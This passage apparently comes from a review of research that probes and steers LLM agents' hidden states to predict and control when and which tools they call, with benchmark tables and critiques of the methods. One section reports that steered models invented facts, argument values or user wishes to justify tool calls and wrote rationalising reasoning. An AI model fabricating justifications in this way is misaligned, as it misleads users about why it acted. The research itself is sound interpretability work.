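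Sun and Kazakov (2026), in *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, studied how tool calls depend on each other. For example, a call that uses a customer's ID to fetch an order depends on the earlier call that returned the ID. They ran Qwen3-32B on the retail tasks in τ-bench and collected 1,129 pairs of calls from 105 conversations. They counted a pair as dependent if the later call's arguments repeated at least four consecutive characters from the earlier call's output, which was true of 286 pairs. They gave a linear probe the hidden states at the ends of both calls and compared it with several predictors that don't use hidden states.

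| Information available to the predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Positions of the two calls in the sequence | 0.792 |
| Positions and tool names | 0.823 |
| Positions, tool names and text overlap | 0.830 |
| Hidden states | 0.869 |

Most of the probe's success could thus come from features visible in the transcript. The probe beat the best text-based predictor by about 0.04 (95% confidence interval 0.012 to 0.063). The labels themselves come from matching text, so a program that repeated the match would score 1.0, which is higher than the predictor that Sun and Kazakov call a ceiling for surface text.

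When they used stricter labels, which require a whole value to reappear in a field of the right type, the probe's AUROC rose to 0.947 and its lead over position alone grew from about 0.08 to 0.29. The probe also responded to the structure of the task more than to particular values. Swapping one ID for another valid one barely changed the dependencies it found, while replacing a tool's result with an empty one changed them clearly. (Only 32 of the 120 swaps affected a value that a later call should have used, so the test could have missed a small effect.)

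For indirect dependencies, which run through a call in between, the lead over position was about 0.16 on the retail tasks. This lead disappeared on TaskBench, where the model plans all its calls at once and their order already reveals most of the structure.

These probes don't forecast a decision, because both calls are already in the text when the probe is applied. Sun and Kazakov also tested whether the agent uses the information the probe detects. They replaced the hidden states at an earlier call with those from a run with a different dependency. The probe's output at the later call shifted slightly, but the agent's next call never changed.

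### Search agents trained by reinforcement learning

*A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) names Search-R1, ReSearch and R1-Searcher as early systems that learned through reinforcement learning to search only when necessary. Probes on these agents could show whether the training strengthens a signal that is present before the reasoning starts or makes the decision depend more on what the model writes.

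Published probes of this kind seem rare at best, and the available evidence concerns the agents' behaviour. *Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method for training a model to recognise when it hasn't found enough evidence. The number of distinct queries rose during training, while it fell for two competing methods, AutoRefine and ReSeek. The trained model also found more of the relevant documents. The researchers take this as a sign that the model recognises the state of its search, but a model that had only learned to keep trying new queries could produce the same results.

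*SearchHorizonBench* (2026) tests whether a forecaster can predict how much further searching would help. It saves an agent's state partway through a task and measures tool utility from that point. Tool utility is the probability of a correct answer if the agent may search again minus the probability if it must answer from the evidence it has. This difference includes the effects of the agent's later queries and final answer. In the main setup, the agent can make at most three more searches.

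The forecaster receives the visible history, including tool results and any reasoning text the model returns, but no hidden states. It could serve as the text-only baseline that the probe studies mostly lack. A probe that read an open-weight agent's hidden states at the same saved points would have to predict more accurately than the forecaster to show that the hidden states contain information the transcript doesn't.

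## Does changing the hidden state change the tool call?

A probe can show that a hidden state predicts a tool call, but not that the state helps cause it. To test for causation, researchers steer the model by changing its hidden state while keeping the prompt and weights the same. They most often find a steering vector by taking a difference of means.

The researchers pick a layer and average the hidden states for requests on which the model called a tool (μ_call) and for requests on which it didn't (μ_none). They then add a multiple of the difference to the hidden state of a new request:

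h' = h + α(μ_call − μ_none)

If hidden states had only two numbers, subtracting an average of (1, 2) from an average of (3, 1) would give the vector (2, −1). Adding this vector at a strength α of 0.5 would change a state of (1, 1) to (2, 0.5). A positive α should produce calls and a negative α should prevent them. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues subtracted averages in the same way to predict correct answers, but they only measured where hidden states lay along the direction and did not change the states.

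If the tool call changes, some later part of the network must respond to the change in the hidden state. A vector of the same length but a different direction should have little effect. Otherwise, the result might only show that a large disturbance disrupts the model.

### Reversing a reasoning model's decision

Esakkiraja and colleagues used steering to test whether the signal their probes found before the reasoning trace affects the final action. They computed the steering vector from hidden states just before the first reasoning token. They tested each combination of model, benchmark and steering direction on 100 examples that they had not used for the probe or the vector. They tried to add calls on examples where the model normally made none, and to suppress calls on examples where it normally made one. The table gives the share of decisions that flipped as the steering strength increased.

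| Model and benchmark | Strength | Calls suppressed | Calls added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 4 / 8 / 12 | 10% / 26% / 49% | 16% / 38% / 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 4 / 8 / 12 | 6% / 12% / 26% | 11% / 32% / 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 4 / 8 / 12 | 10% / 9% / 11% | 3% / 13% / 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 10 / 20 / 30 | 9% / 27% / 58% | 29% / 52% / 79% |

(Another table in the paper counts 45 suppressed calls instead of 49 for Qwen3-4B on When2Call.)

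As a control, the researchers steered with a vector for an unrelated decision, choosing between "true" and "false" on logic problems. This vector flipped no decisions on either benchmark, so the effect depends on the vector's direction and not just its size.

The experiment is weaker evidence about when the model decides, because the researchers took the vector from the moment before reasoning but added it both while the model read the prompt and while it wrote. With reasoning switched off, the same vector flipped fewer of Qwen3-4B's decisions. On When2Call at the highest strength, it suppressed 18% of calls and added 29%. The vector's effect may build up over the hundreds of tokens in a reasoning trace. Adding it only at the last prompt token would show how much the early state contributes by itself.

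### Does the reasoning justify the call or produce it?

When steering added a call, the model's reasoning usually included a justification for it. When asked to play "Baby Shark" with only a tool for setting the volume, Qwen3-4B normally declines. With steering at a strength of 12, it still wrote that the request was about playing music, not adjusting volume, but then concluded that it should set the volume to 100 and called the tool.

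Suppression more often led to hesitation. When asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, the steered model wrote nearly three times as much reasoning, including doubts about whether the tool needed a state as well as a city, and replied with a request for more details instead of searching. When asked about the weather in Quintana Roo, it wrote 3.6 times as much as usual but still made the same call.

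Two language models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared each steered response with the normal one and assigned the change to one of six categories. They agreed on the category for 58 of the calls that Qwen3-4B made on When2Call only when steered. In 53 of these, Qwen3-4B invented facts, argument values or user wishes to support the call. In the other five, it acknowledged an obstacle but dismissed it. The judges also agreed on 27 of the calls that steering suppressed, and in 18 of those the main change was longer deliberation.

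The judges knew which response was steered and in which direction, which may have influenced their choices. The format of a tool call could also explain many of the inventions. On When2Call, the model often shouldn't call a tool because none fits or a required detail is missing, so if it calls one anyway, it has to make something up.

Esakkiraja and colleagues interpret such traces as rationalisations of the flipped decision. But the vector was also active while the model wrote the trace, so it may have changed the reasoning, which may then have led to the call. Researchers could test this by giving the steered trace to the unsteered model and letting it choose the action. If it made the same call, the text alone would be enough to produce the flip. Otherwise, the vector must also affect the decision in some way that the text doesn't capture.

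### Controlling how often a model calls

In *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) got larger effects from five models that acted without reasoning first. They gave each model a search tool, a calculator and a Python interpreter, with a prompt that allowed tool use but didn't require it. They ranked a few thousand questions by the probability that the model's first output token would open a tool call, and took the top and bottom tenths within each type of question. They used the difference between the two groups' average hidden states as the steering vector.

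At a steering strength of −2, none of the five models called a tool. At +2, four called one on every question, and Qwen3-4B called one on 82%, compared with 7% without steering. Qwen3-4B still chose suitable tools. It used search for all of its calls on trivia, the calculator for 99% of its calls on maths problems, and Python for 90% of its calls on tasks with strings and dates. The vector mainly changed whether the model called a tool, not which one it picked. At high strengths, however, Gemma 4 and GPT-OSS-20B sometimes wrote the names of tools that weren't on the list.

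The effect of steering depended strongly on the layer. In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, steering before layer 7 barely changed the probability of a call. At layer 22, moving the steering strength from −4 to +4 changed the log-probability of the call marker by 37 nats, a factor of about 10¹⁶ in probability. The effect was erratic at later layers. At layer 27, a strength of −2 lowered the log-probability by 11.6 nats, but −4 lowered it by only 3.9.

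The vector also suppressed calls to six tools that weren't used to build it, such as translation and email. For five of the six, it worked better than a vector made from that tool's own requests. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model has a shared direction for calling any tool. But every call opens with the same marker, so a vector that only lowered the marker's score would also suppress calls to all six tools, and they don't report a control for this.

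Steering seems to add calls where they are useful. In tests of Qwen3-4B on trivia about subjects of varying popularity, it added searches mainly on obscure subjects. Without steering, the model's probability of opening with a call hardly varied with popularity. With live search results, accuracy on one set of trivia rose from 29% to 56%, with about 1.1 searches per question. That result is a poor test of selectivity, because all the questions came from the least popular tenth, where a search is nearly always worthwhile.

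### Steering with a direction for need

These two vectors came from the model's tendency to call. In *ASA*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead computed a need direction by subtracting the average hidden state for requests that don't need a tool from the average for those that do. Their result bears on Cheng and colleagues' suggestion that models represent need but fail to act on it. If the need direction had no influence on calls, moving a hidden state along it should not change what the model does.

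In Qwen2.5-1.5B, adding the vector raised the logit of the call marker by 0.84 on average, and subtracting it lowered the logit by 0.94. A random vector of the same length changed the logit by only 0.05. But the labels don't depend on what this model can do without a tool, so the vector may represent whether a request looks suited to a tool rather than the model's estimate of its own limits.

The full ASA method combines the vector with probes:

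1. A small classifier reads the last prompt token at one middle layer and assigns the request to code, maths, search or translation.
2. A linear probe for that domain estimates the probability that the request needs a tool.
3. If the probability is high, the harness adds the sum of a general need vector, with an adjustable weight, and a vector for the domain. If it is low, the harness subtracts the sum, and if it is near 0.5, the harness does nothing.
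4. The model continues without further steering.

The published rates imply a test set of 96 requests that needed a tool and 96 that didn't. The table gives the number of requests in each group on which the model called a tool.

| Version | Tool needed | Tool not needed |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 11 | 14 |
| Full ASA | 34 | 5 |
| Vector always added | 35 | 48 |
| General vector only | 38 | 8 |
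| Domain vector only | 12 | 21 |
| Mismatched domain vector | 41 | 11 |
| Random vector | 10 | 8 |

Always adding the vector produced 24 more needed calls and 34 more unneeded ones, so the vector made calls more common but not more selective. The selectivity came from the probe. Wang and colleagues report that ASA raised the F1 score, which balances missed calls against needless ones, from 0.18 to 0.50. The general vector alone scored 0.54 and the mismatched version 0.55, although they say the full system gives the best balance. Both also produced more valid calls on requests that needed one (31 and 32, against 27), so the domain vectors seem to have added little.

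Even the full system missed 62 of the 96 needed calls, although a probe at the same layer had separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.9996. In a 0.5-billion-parameter model, the probe reached 0.9994, but the model made no calls with or without steering. The researchers conclude that steering can't create the ability to use tools in a model that lacks it.

### Steering only at a heading

In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) steered five Mistral and Llama models only at the points where the models chose their next step. They had the models begin each step with a heading, such as "Reasoning", "Code" or "Search". To get a steering vector, they averaged the hidden states at the marker that starts each heading, then subtracted the average for a tool heading from the average for "Reasoning". Adding this vector suppresses tool calls,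 and removing the hidden state's component along it should do the opposite.

The table gives the average number of tool calls per question. The maths tasks used code, and the time tasks used search for up-to-date facts.

| Model | Maths: normal / added / removed | Time: normal / added / removed |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 3.90 / 0.56 / 4.82 | 1.67 / 1.12 / 2.92 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.93 / 0.35 / 2.25 | 2.05 / 1.50 / 3.87 |
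| Mistral Nemo 12B | 2.35 / 0.52 / 2.66 | 1.19 / 1.20 / 1.87 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.55 / 0.13 / 2.21 | 1.73 / 1.48 / 3.20 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.53 / 0.82 / 4.31 | 2.08 / 1.90 / 2.99 |

Adding the vector prevented most code calls but far fewer searches, and for Mistral Nemo it prevented no searches on average. It also lowered accuracy on the time tasks by 10 to 14 points. Chen and colleagues attribute this drop to the loss of needed searches, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral Nemo lost 12 points while searching as often as before. Removing the component increased searches, yet accuracy still fell by 9 to 15 points. Both interventions probably disturbed something other than the decision to search.

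The vector's effect doesn't depend entirely on the word "Code". With Llama 3.1 8B, it prevented 70% of calls when the researchers renamed the heading "Action_B", and 64% when the model wrote its actions in JSON, a structured text format. The format still matters, though, because a vector built from JSON responses prevented only 16% of calls made under headings.

The researchers describe this as causal control without clean linear structure. The hidden states at tool headings spread widely, with two peaks, rather than all pointing away from the suppression vector. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, they were almost at right angles to it, yet a linear probe perfectly separated code headings from reasoning headings. When the researchers steered with vectors of equal length, the vector that best separated the headings was not the one that best suppressed calls.

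| Vector added to Llama 3.1 70B | AUROC | Code calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.945 | 0.235 |
| Linear probe | 1.000 | 1.235 |
| Random | 0.614 | 1.680 |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 0.631 | 1.755 |

The probe direction that best predicts a tool call can be a poor direction for steering. Suppose one number in the hidden state is the call signal plus noise, and another is the same noise alone. A probe subtracts the second from the first, which cancels the noise and separates calls from non-calls perfectly. But steering along the probe's direction also changes the second number, which has no effect on calls, so part of the change does nothing. Steering along the difference of means changes only the first number, because the second has the same average for calls and non-calls.

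The study also compares the vectors for code, search and asking the user a question, and finds cosine similarities from 0.32 to 0.64. The researchers take this as evidence that different tools have largely distinct representations. However, each vector runs from the average for the "Reasoning" heading to the average for a tool heading, so two vectors would have a cosine of 0.5 if the three averages were equally far apart. These similarities are therefore not evidence for a general tool direction, and they don't measure how much the tools' representations have in common.

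### Switching from one tool to another

Wu and colleagues steered which tool the model calls rather than whether it calls one. Their prompts began the tool call for the model, so it only had to write a name. To move from tool a to tool b, they subtracted the tool vector for a from the one for b and added 0.7 times the difference:

h' = h + 0.7(t_b − t_a)

They did this once, at the last prompt token in the last layer. They tested all 210 ordered pairs of the 15 tools, each on a request they had not used to compute the tool vectors. Across eight assistant models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, steering switched the call in 56% to 78% of pairs. Without steering, the models named the target tool in at most 1% of pairs. Random vectors of the same length switched the call in at most 3 of the 210 pairs at any tested layer.

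Many of the failures occur because models write tool names one token at a time. An edit at the last layer affects only the first token, and four of the tools have names that begin with "get". If steering pushes a weather request towards "get_news", the model still writes "get" and then finishes with "get_weather". This rules out all 12 switches between "get" tools. A request for any of the other 11 tools can be switched to at most one of the four, which rules out 33 more and leaves 165 possible switches. The three best models each made 161 to 163 of them.

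Steering never switched the call between near-synonyms such as "send_email" and "send_message". Wu and colleagues attribute this to the tools' vectors being nearly parallel, which leaves little difference for steering to add. Both names also start with "send", so editing only the first token might have failed even if the vectors had differed more.

On real tools from ToolBench, the method usually reached the right domain but not the right API. The list contained three APIs in each of five domains, and names within a domain shared their first token. The eight models started with the target domain's token in 87% to 100% of cases but wrote the full target name in only 23% to 37%. These rates are consistent with steering selecting the domain and the model then completing one of the three names by default. A vector built only from domain averages had the same successes and failures on the three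 models tested.

The switched calls could still look sensible. When steering made Gemma 3 4B respond to a question about the weather in Tokyo with a search, the model wrote the query "weather in Tokyo". But when steering made it respond to a request to translate "hello" by calling the music player, it gave "hello" as the song title. The researchers got similar arguments by just writing the new tool's name for the model, so the arguments may follow from the name alone.

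### Changing the choice or raising a name's score

At the last layer, adding a positive multiple of a token's output weights to the hidden state makes that token more likely, whatever the model would otherwise have chosen. A vector that only raised a token's probability in this way would change the model's tool calls without showing anything about how the model chooses them.

Wu and colleagues therefore built an "output direction" from the output weights of the tool names. They gave each tool a name with a unique first token, then compared the output direction, layer by layer, with a steering vector of the same length in one Gemma, one Qwen and one Llama model. At the last layer, the output direction switched at least as many calls as the steering vector. In the middle layers, the steering vector switched more in all three models.

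They also removed the parts of the steering vector that lay along the output directions of all 15 tools, and rescaled the rest to the original length. In the middle layers where the steering vector had its largest advantage, the remainder switched tools 92% to 100% as often as the full vector. At the last layer, it switched at most 2 of 210 pairs. The removed part, which raises the names' scores, therefore accounts for nearly all of the switching at the last layer but hardly any in the middle layers. When the change is made in the middle layers, later layers must turn the remainder into a choice of name.

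The middle-layer result could also come from a change in the request's apparent subject. Each tool vector averages requests about one subject, so steering may make a weather request look like a news request, for which the model would normally choose the news tool. On the airline tasks, where all the tools share a topic, last-layer steering still switched 52% of pairs for Gemma 3 4B and 44% for Qwen3-4B. Broad topic can't explain those switches, though narrower differences between requests might.

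Activation patching tests whether the direction matters in states that the model reaches by itself. The researchers ran the model on two requests that needed different tools and inserted the difference between the two runs' hidden states into the first run. Suppose the weather tool's logit is 4 points above the news tool's on a weather request and 4 points below it on a news request. A patch that makes the two logits equal closes half of the gap between the runs.

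At 29 layers across five models, the full patch closed at least a fifth of the gap. At those layers, inserting only the part of the difference along the steering vector had 30% to 84% of the full patch's effect. Random directions had less effect. One direction among thousands therefore accounts for a substantial share of the natural difference between requests, although other dimensions also contribute.

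The researchers also patched individual attention heads and feed-forward layers. In Gemma 3 4B, two attention heads in the middle layers had the largest effects. In Qwen3-4B, the strongest attention heads and feed-forward layers had effects of similar size, all much smaller than those of the two Gemma heads. These components influence the choice, but the experiments don't show the complete mechanism.

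### Does the model normally use these directions?

Even if adding a direction to the hidden state changes a call, that direction may have little to do with how the model decides on its own. A large enough vector can push the hidden state beyond anything the model produces naturally. Comparison with random vectors of the same length helps rule out the effect of size alone, but it doesn't show that the model would reach the steered state without intervention. The patches avoid much of this problem for tool choice because they insert only differences that occur between real requests.

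Chen and colleagues ran a comparable test on the decision to call a tool at all, fixing the hidden state's position along the steering direction at a chosen value. In Gemma 4, moving this position from two standard deviations below its usual average to two above raised the call rate from 1% to 100%. Most of that range occurs without intervention, so the direction probably plays a large part in Gemma's decision.

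In Qwen3-4B, the same change raised the call rate only from 1% to 11%, and setting the position to three standard deviations above the average raised it to 16%, while ordinary steering had reached 82%. The researchers suggest that fixing the position erases useful differences between questions. How far the state moves may also matter. If positions along the direction follow a normal distribution, the averages of the top and bottom tenths differ by at most about 3.5 standard deviations. Steering at a strength of 2 could then move a state by up to seven standard deviations, well outside the range of the test and perhaps outside anything the model normally produces.

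They also removed the direction from Gemma 4's hidden states. Before the removal, the model searched on 95% of questions about obscure subjects and 69% of questions about popular ones. Afterward, it searched on 99% and 97%. Chen and colleagues conclude that this direction carries the signal separating known from unknown questions. But the usual position along the direction is below zero, so removing the direction, which sets the position to zero, also raised the overall call rate. Two rates near 100% can't differ by much. Fixing the position at a value that keeps the overall rate near 80% would be a fairer test.

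Low flip rates are equally hard to interpret. On When2Call, steering still suppressed only about 10% of GLM's calls when its strength was tripled. The chosen layer may be a poor place to suppress calls in that model, or the rest of the network may compensate. The task also matters. A model can always search for a trivia answer, but if a user asks to hear "Baby Shark" and no listed tool can play it, steering must overcome strong evidence in the prompt to add a call. This may help explain why steering worked better on Chen and colleagues' questions, although the two studies' steering strengths aren't comparable because their vectors have different lengths.

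A flip rate also misses any effect that is too small to trigger a call. If the call marker's logit is 2 points below the best alternative, raising it by 0.84 makes a call more likely, but a model that always picks the most probable token still won't make one. Wu and colleagues saw the same threshold effect when they gradually increased the strength of the intervention. The hidden state moved smoothly from one tool vector towards the other, but the tool name the model wrote changed all at once. Reporting the change in the marker's logit for every example, as well as the flips, would show whether the direction had no effect or one too small to change the call.

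## Can these predictors improve the decisions of a working agent?

A predictor helps an agent only if acting on it gives more correct answers for the same number of calls, or as many correct answers with fewer calls. Steering can change how often a model calls a tool, but it requires modifying the hidden states while the model runs. Several simpler systems only read the hidden states. In these systems, the harness compares a probe's score with a threshold, then writes part of the model's output to push it towards a call or a direct answer.

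### Probe&Prefill

Sun and colleagues built such a system, Probe&Prefill, around the need probe they had trained on their When2Tool benchmark. It handles each request as follows:

1. The model reads the prompt, and the harness stores the hidden states that the probe uses.
2. The probe turns them into p, an estimate of the probability that the model would fail without a tool.
3. If p is below a threshold τ, the harness starts the model's reply with "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise it starts the reply with "I need to use a tool for this question."
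4. The model continues from that sentence, and may still do the opposite.

The extra work takes less than a millisecond. A higher τ produces more direct answers and fewer calls. (The paper's description of the method has this the wrong way round, but its results follow the rule given here.)

At τ = 0.5, the system made 38% fewer calls than the models did with a neutral prompt, and accuracy fell by 1.7 points. Both figures are averages over six models that behaved very differently on the 2,250 single-call test tasks.

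| Model | Accuracy, neutral prompt | Accuracy, Probe&Prefill | Change in calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 88.2% | 88.3% | −21% |
| Qwen3-4B | 89.2% | 88.5% | −38% |
| Qwen3-14B | 93.7% | 92.4% | −45% |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.1% | 90.1% | −52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.5% | 69.7% | −36% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.1% | 88.3% | −34% |

Without Llama 3.3 70B, the average loss would be 3.1 points. That model's gain probably has little to do with the probe. At every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, the model's accuracy stayed between 88.3% and 89.2%, and it made between 2,804 and 2,976 tool calls. At 0.9, most tasks must have received the sentence about solving the task directly, but the model kept calling tools. Giving every task the same opening sentence would show how much of the gain comes from the sentence alone.

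The loss for Llama 3.1 8B also seems to come mainly from the sentence. The model's accuracy was already down to 69.2% at τ = 0.1, where the harness seldom suggests a direct answer. Sun and colleagues also tested a "hard" prefill, which forces the choice by writing the opening characters of a tool call or a final answer. Accuracy with the hard prefill was 79.9% at the same threshold but fell to 69.6% at τ = 0.5, so the model did badly with either prefill once the harness skipped many calls. Simply asking the model to use tools sparingly gave 81.4% accuracy with 23% fewer calls.

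The evidence for the method is stronger on the Qwen models. Qwen3-4B scored 81.7% with the hard prefill at τ = 0.5, about 7 points lower than with the sentence, while making only slightly fewer calls. The model could ignore the sentence, which apparently let it correct some of the probe's mistakes.

Probe&Prefill also removed calls mostly from easy tasks, where they were less likely to be needed. Averaged over the six models, it removed 0.66 calls per easy task and 0.24 per hard task, and accuracy on the hard tasks fell by 0.8 points. The prompt asking for sparing use removed 0.55 calls per easy task and 0.35 per hard task, and accuracy on the hard tasks fell by 11.1 points.

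On tasks that chain three steps, Qwen3-4B made 75% fewer calls, and its accuracy rose from 82.1% to 85.3%. Sun and colleagues chose the best threshold for each model after seeing the test results, which makes these gains look larger. Surprisingly, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy rose from 21.2% to 59.2% while its calls fell from 1,180 to 85. When a prompt forbade tools, the model made about as few calls (108), but its accuracy was only 26.7%. The opening sentence must therefore do more than prevent calls. It may lead the model to work through the steps before it answers.

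### Simpler signals and fine-tuning

Sun and colleagues tested whether the probe itself matters by keeping the opening sentences and changing the signal that chooses between them. For "self-ask", they asked Qwen3-4B whether it could solve the task without tools and used the probability it gave to "No" as the signal. For "first-token likelihood", they used the probability that the model's first output token opens a tool call. The table gives accuracy, with calls per task in brackets.

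| Signal | Moderate cut-off | Stricter cut-off | Strictest cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 90.4% (0.76) | 88.5% (0.58) | 74.7% (0.29) |
| Self-ask | 87.1% (0.76) | 85.5% (0.62) | 77.5% (0.36) |
| First-token likelihood | 85.6% (0.76) | 82.9% (0.60) | 75.2% (0.32) |

At 0.76 calls per task, the probe beats self-ask by 3.3 points, or about 74 tasks. This is good evidence that the probe is a better guide to when to make a call than the model's own inclination. The comparison is somewhat unfair to self-ask, because only the probe was trained on records of the model's successes and failures.

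Fine-tuning uses such records to change the model's weights. Sun and colleagues trained three models to imitate direct answers on tasks they could solve without tools, and full tool-using solutions on the rest. With 900 examples, accuracy rose by 2 to 3 points, but only Qwen3-1.7B made noticeably fewer calls (18%). For that model, fine-tuning was arguably better than Probe&Prefill, because it reached 91.0% accuracy, compared with 88.3%, and made only 4% more calls.

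Training on more data didn't reduce Qwen3-4B's calls much. The model averaged 0.941 calls per task before training. After full fine-tuning on 6,000 examples, it scored 90.0% with 0.998 calls per task. With LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, it scored 89.6% with 0.937 calls. Sun and colleagues accept that other training objectives might do better. They cite Xu and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned models to call tools only when their confidence was low and cut calls by about half on arithmetic and question answering.

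### Six search benchmarks

The same group also gave Qwen3-4B a search tool and ran Probe&Prefill on the six question-answering sets from their transfer test, using the probe trained on each set. The table gives accuracy, with the total number of searches in brackets.

| Question set | Neutral prompt | Most accurate prompt | "Tool use is mandatory" | Probe&Prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 44.8% (263) | 45.6% (272) | 44.8% (252) | 42.0% (248) |
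| TriviaQA | 69.6% (344) | 69.6% (344) | 68.8% (289) | 69.2% (275) |
| HotpotQA | 26.0% (802) | 27.2% (713) | 26.0% (367) | 28.8% (404) |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 36.4% (670) | 41.2% (706) | 36.0% (312) | 39.2% (297) |
| Bamboogle | 25.4% (188) | 33.3% (145) | 30.2% (78) | 34.9% (87) |
| MuSiQue | 19.6% (829) | 20.4% (362) | 20.4% (362) | 20.4% (431) |

Probe&Prefill clearly lost on Natural Questions, and on MuSiQue a prompt matched its accuracy with fewer searches. On 2WikiMultihopQA, it was more accurate than the neutral prompt and made 56% fewer searches. According to the paper's summary, it beat the best baseline there, at 38.4%, but the full results include a prompt that reached 41.2% with more than twice as many searches.

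The fourth column suggests that much of the saving on chained questions does not come from predicting need. Qwen3-4B averaged more than three searches per HotpotQA question with the neutral prompt. When the prompt made tool use mandatory, it searched less than half as often and was just as accurate, perhaps because it stopped repeating searches. Compared with that prompt, Probe&Prefill gained seven correct answers on HotpotQA, eight on 2WikiMultihopQA and three on Bamboogle. These margins are small, and Sun and colleagues again reported results at the best threshold for each set.

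### Forcing the call to follow the probe

Cheng and colleagues used their need probe more directly. They forced the model to write the marker that opens a tool call when the probe predicted that a question needed a tool, and blocked the marker otherwise. The table shows how often, on held-out questions, the model called a tool it didn't need or failed to call one it needed. The last column gives this rate for a model that never calls a tool, calculated from the need labels for the full datasets.

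| Model and questions | Model's own choice | Forced to follow the probe | Never calling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 41.6% | 9.4% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | 30.5% | 19.9% | 26.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 37.8% | 14.8% | 40.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 28.7% | 15.9% | 27.9% |

When the harness uses the probe to decide whether to call the tool, the decision is wrong only where the probe is wrong. The third column is therefore the probe's error rate, and it doesn't show that the model has become better at using the information in its hidden states. For Qwen3-8B on arithmetic, removing the calculator would achieve more than four-fifths of the improvement. The result for Llama 3.1 8B on arithmetic is more impressive, because neither always calling the calculator nor never calling it would come close.

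The reported results also don't include how many answers were correct. Blocking a needless calculator call removes a mismatch without improving the answer. Forcing a call may not help either if the model writes the wrong expression or doesn't use the result.

### What a call is worth

An operator wants to know whether the expected benefit of a call exceeds its cost. Suppose the model would fail without the tool with probability q. Let r be the chance that the tool turns a wrong answer into a right one, and h the chance that it turns a right answer into a wrong one. The expected gain in correct answers is

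gain = q × r − (1 − q) × h

If a correct answer is worth v and a call costs c, the call pays when v × gain is greater than c. Solving for q gives the break-even point:

q* = (c/v + h) / (r + h)

For a rough example, take r = 0.44 and h = 0.32, the rates at which search moved GPT-OSS-120B's descriptions up and down a quality band in experiments by Wu, Lee and colleagues. Treat each move up as a wrong answer corrected and each move down as a correct answer made wrong. Suppose a correct answer is worth 10 cents and a search costs 1 cent. At q = 0.7, the expected gain is 0.212 correct answers, worth 2.1 cents, so the harness should search. At q = 0.5, the gain is 0.06, worth 0.6 cents, so it should not. The break-even point is q = 0.55. It would still be 0.42 if searches were free, because search makes some correct answers wrong.

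For a reliable calculator, with r = 0.95, h = 0.01 and the same prices, the break-even point drops to about 0.11. Using one threshold for all tools would therefore lead to too many searches or too few calculator calls.

This rule needs q to be a true probability, which a high AUROC doesn't guarantee. Sun and colleagues divide the probe's raw score by 2 before converting it into p, and they chose 2 because it worked well. On Qwen3-4B at τ = 0.9, this division leads to 657 calls instead of 931. Before using the rule, an operator would have to check how often the model fails when p is, say, 0.6.

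### Spending a limited number of calls

Wu, Lee and colleagues consider affordability (whether the gain from a call justifies its cost) as well as need and utility. With a budget of K calls, the best policy uses them on the K questions with the largest positive gains.

The models by themselves were poor at choosing searches within a budget. The researchers put a price per search and a total budget into the prompt, and updated the number of searches made so far after each of 500 questions. Most models exceeded the budget even when the prompt also gave the number of searches left, and all of them did when they had to work that number out. Mentioning the cost also made most models choose slightly less useful searches, and made Mistral and Llama 3.2 3B choose much less useful ones.

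Better choices about when to search would help even a strong model. On the 500 entity descriptions, GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without search, 0.86 when it always searched, and 0.85 when it chose whether to search. Picking the better of the two answers for each entity would score 0.94. Part of that gap is luck, because the better of two noisy scores is higher on average than either one, so no predictor used before answering could close it completely.

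For the open-weight models, the researchers used their need probe (the "need estimator" in the table below) to allocate tool calls. The harness allowed the tool on the K highest-scoring questions among those the probe classed as needing help. They compared this with letting the model decide and allowing only its first K calls. The table shows some results for a budget of 40%. The two policies marked with a percentage used less of the budget.

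| Model and task | No tool | Tool every time | Model's first calls | Need estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B (instruction-tuned), entities | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Gemma 3 27B, entities | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B, multiplication | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, users' factual questions | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.57 (38%) | 0.53 |
| Mistral Small 24B, hard word problems | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.51 (5%) | 0.43 |

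Across all six models and five of the six tasks, the estimator scored higher than the rival policy in 19 of 30 comparisons, the same in 4 and lower in 7. The sixth task, squaring very long numbers, is excluded because it has no usable need labels for two models. The rival policy is weak where a model makes a call on nearly every input, as in the first three rows, because its first calls are then close to a random sample. A random 40% would score about 0.74, 0.68 and 0.65 in those rows.

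In the last row, the system predicted need but ignored utility, and accuracy fell by 8 points. Mistral used the calculator so badly on those problems that it did best without it. The estimator correctly flagged hard problems, so the harness supplied the calculator anyway.

Wu, Lee and colleagues also trained networks to predict utility. On the entity task, the networks' AUROC ranged from 0.56 to 0.69, compared with 0.55 to 0.80 for predicting need, and adding a description of the tool to the input did not consistently help.

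The Adaptive-RAG classifier, retrained on the same need labels, served as a text-only baseline. For GPT-OSS-120B on the entity task, it scored 0.71 with 348 searches, about what 348 randomly chosen searches would score. The hidden-state estimator scored 0.78 with 351. The text classifier had only about 400 training examples at a time, so more data might have narrowed the gap.

### Catching a wrong call before it runs

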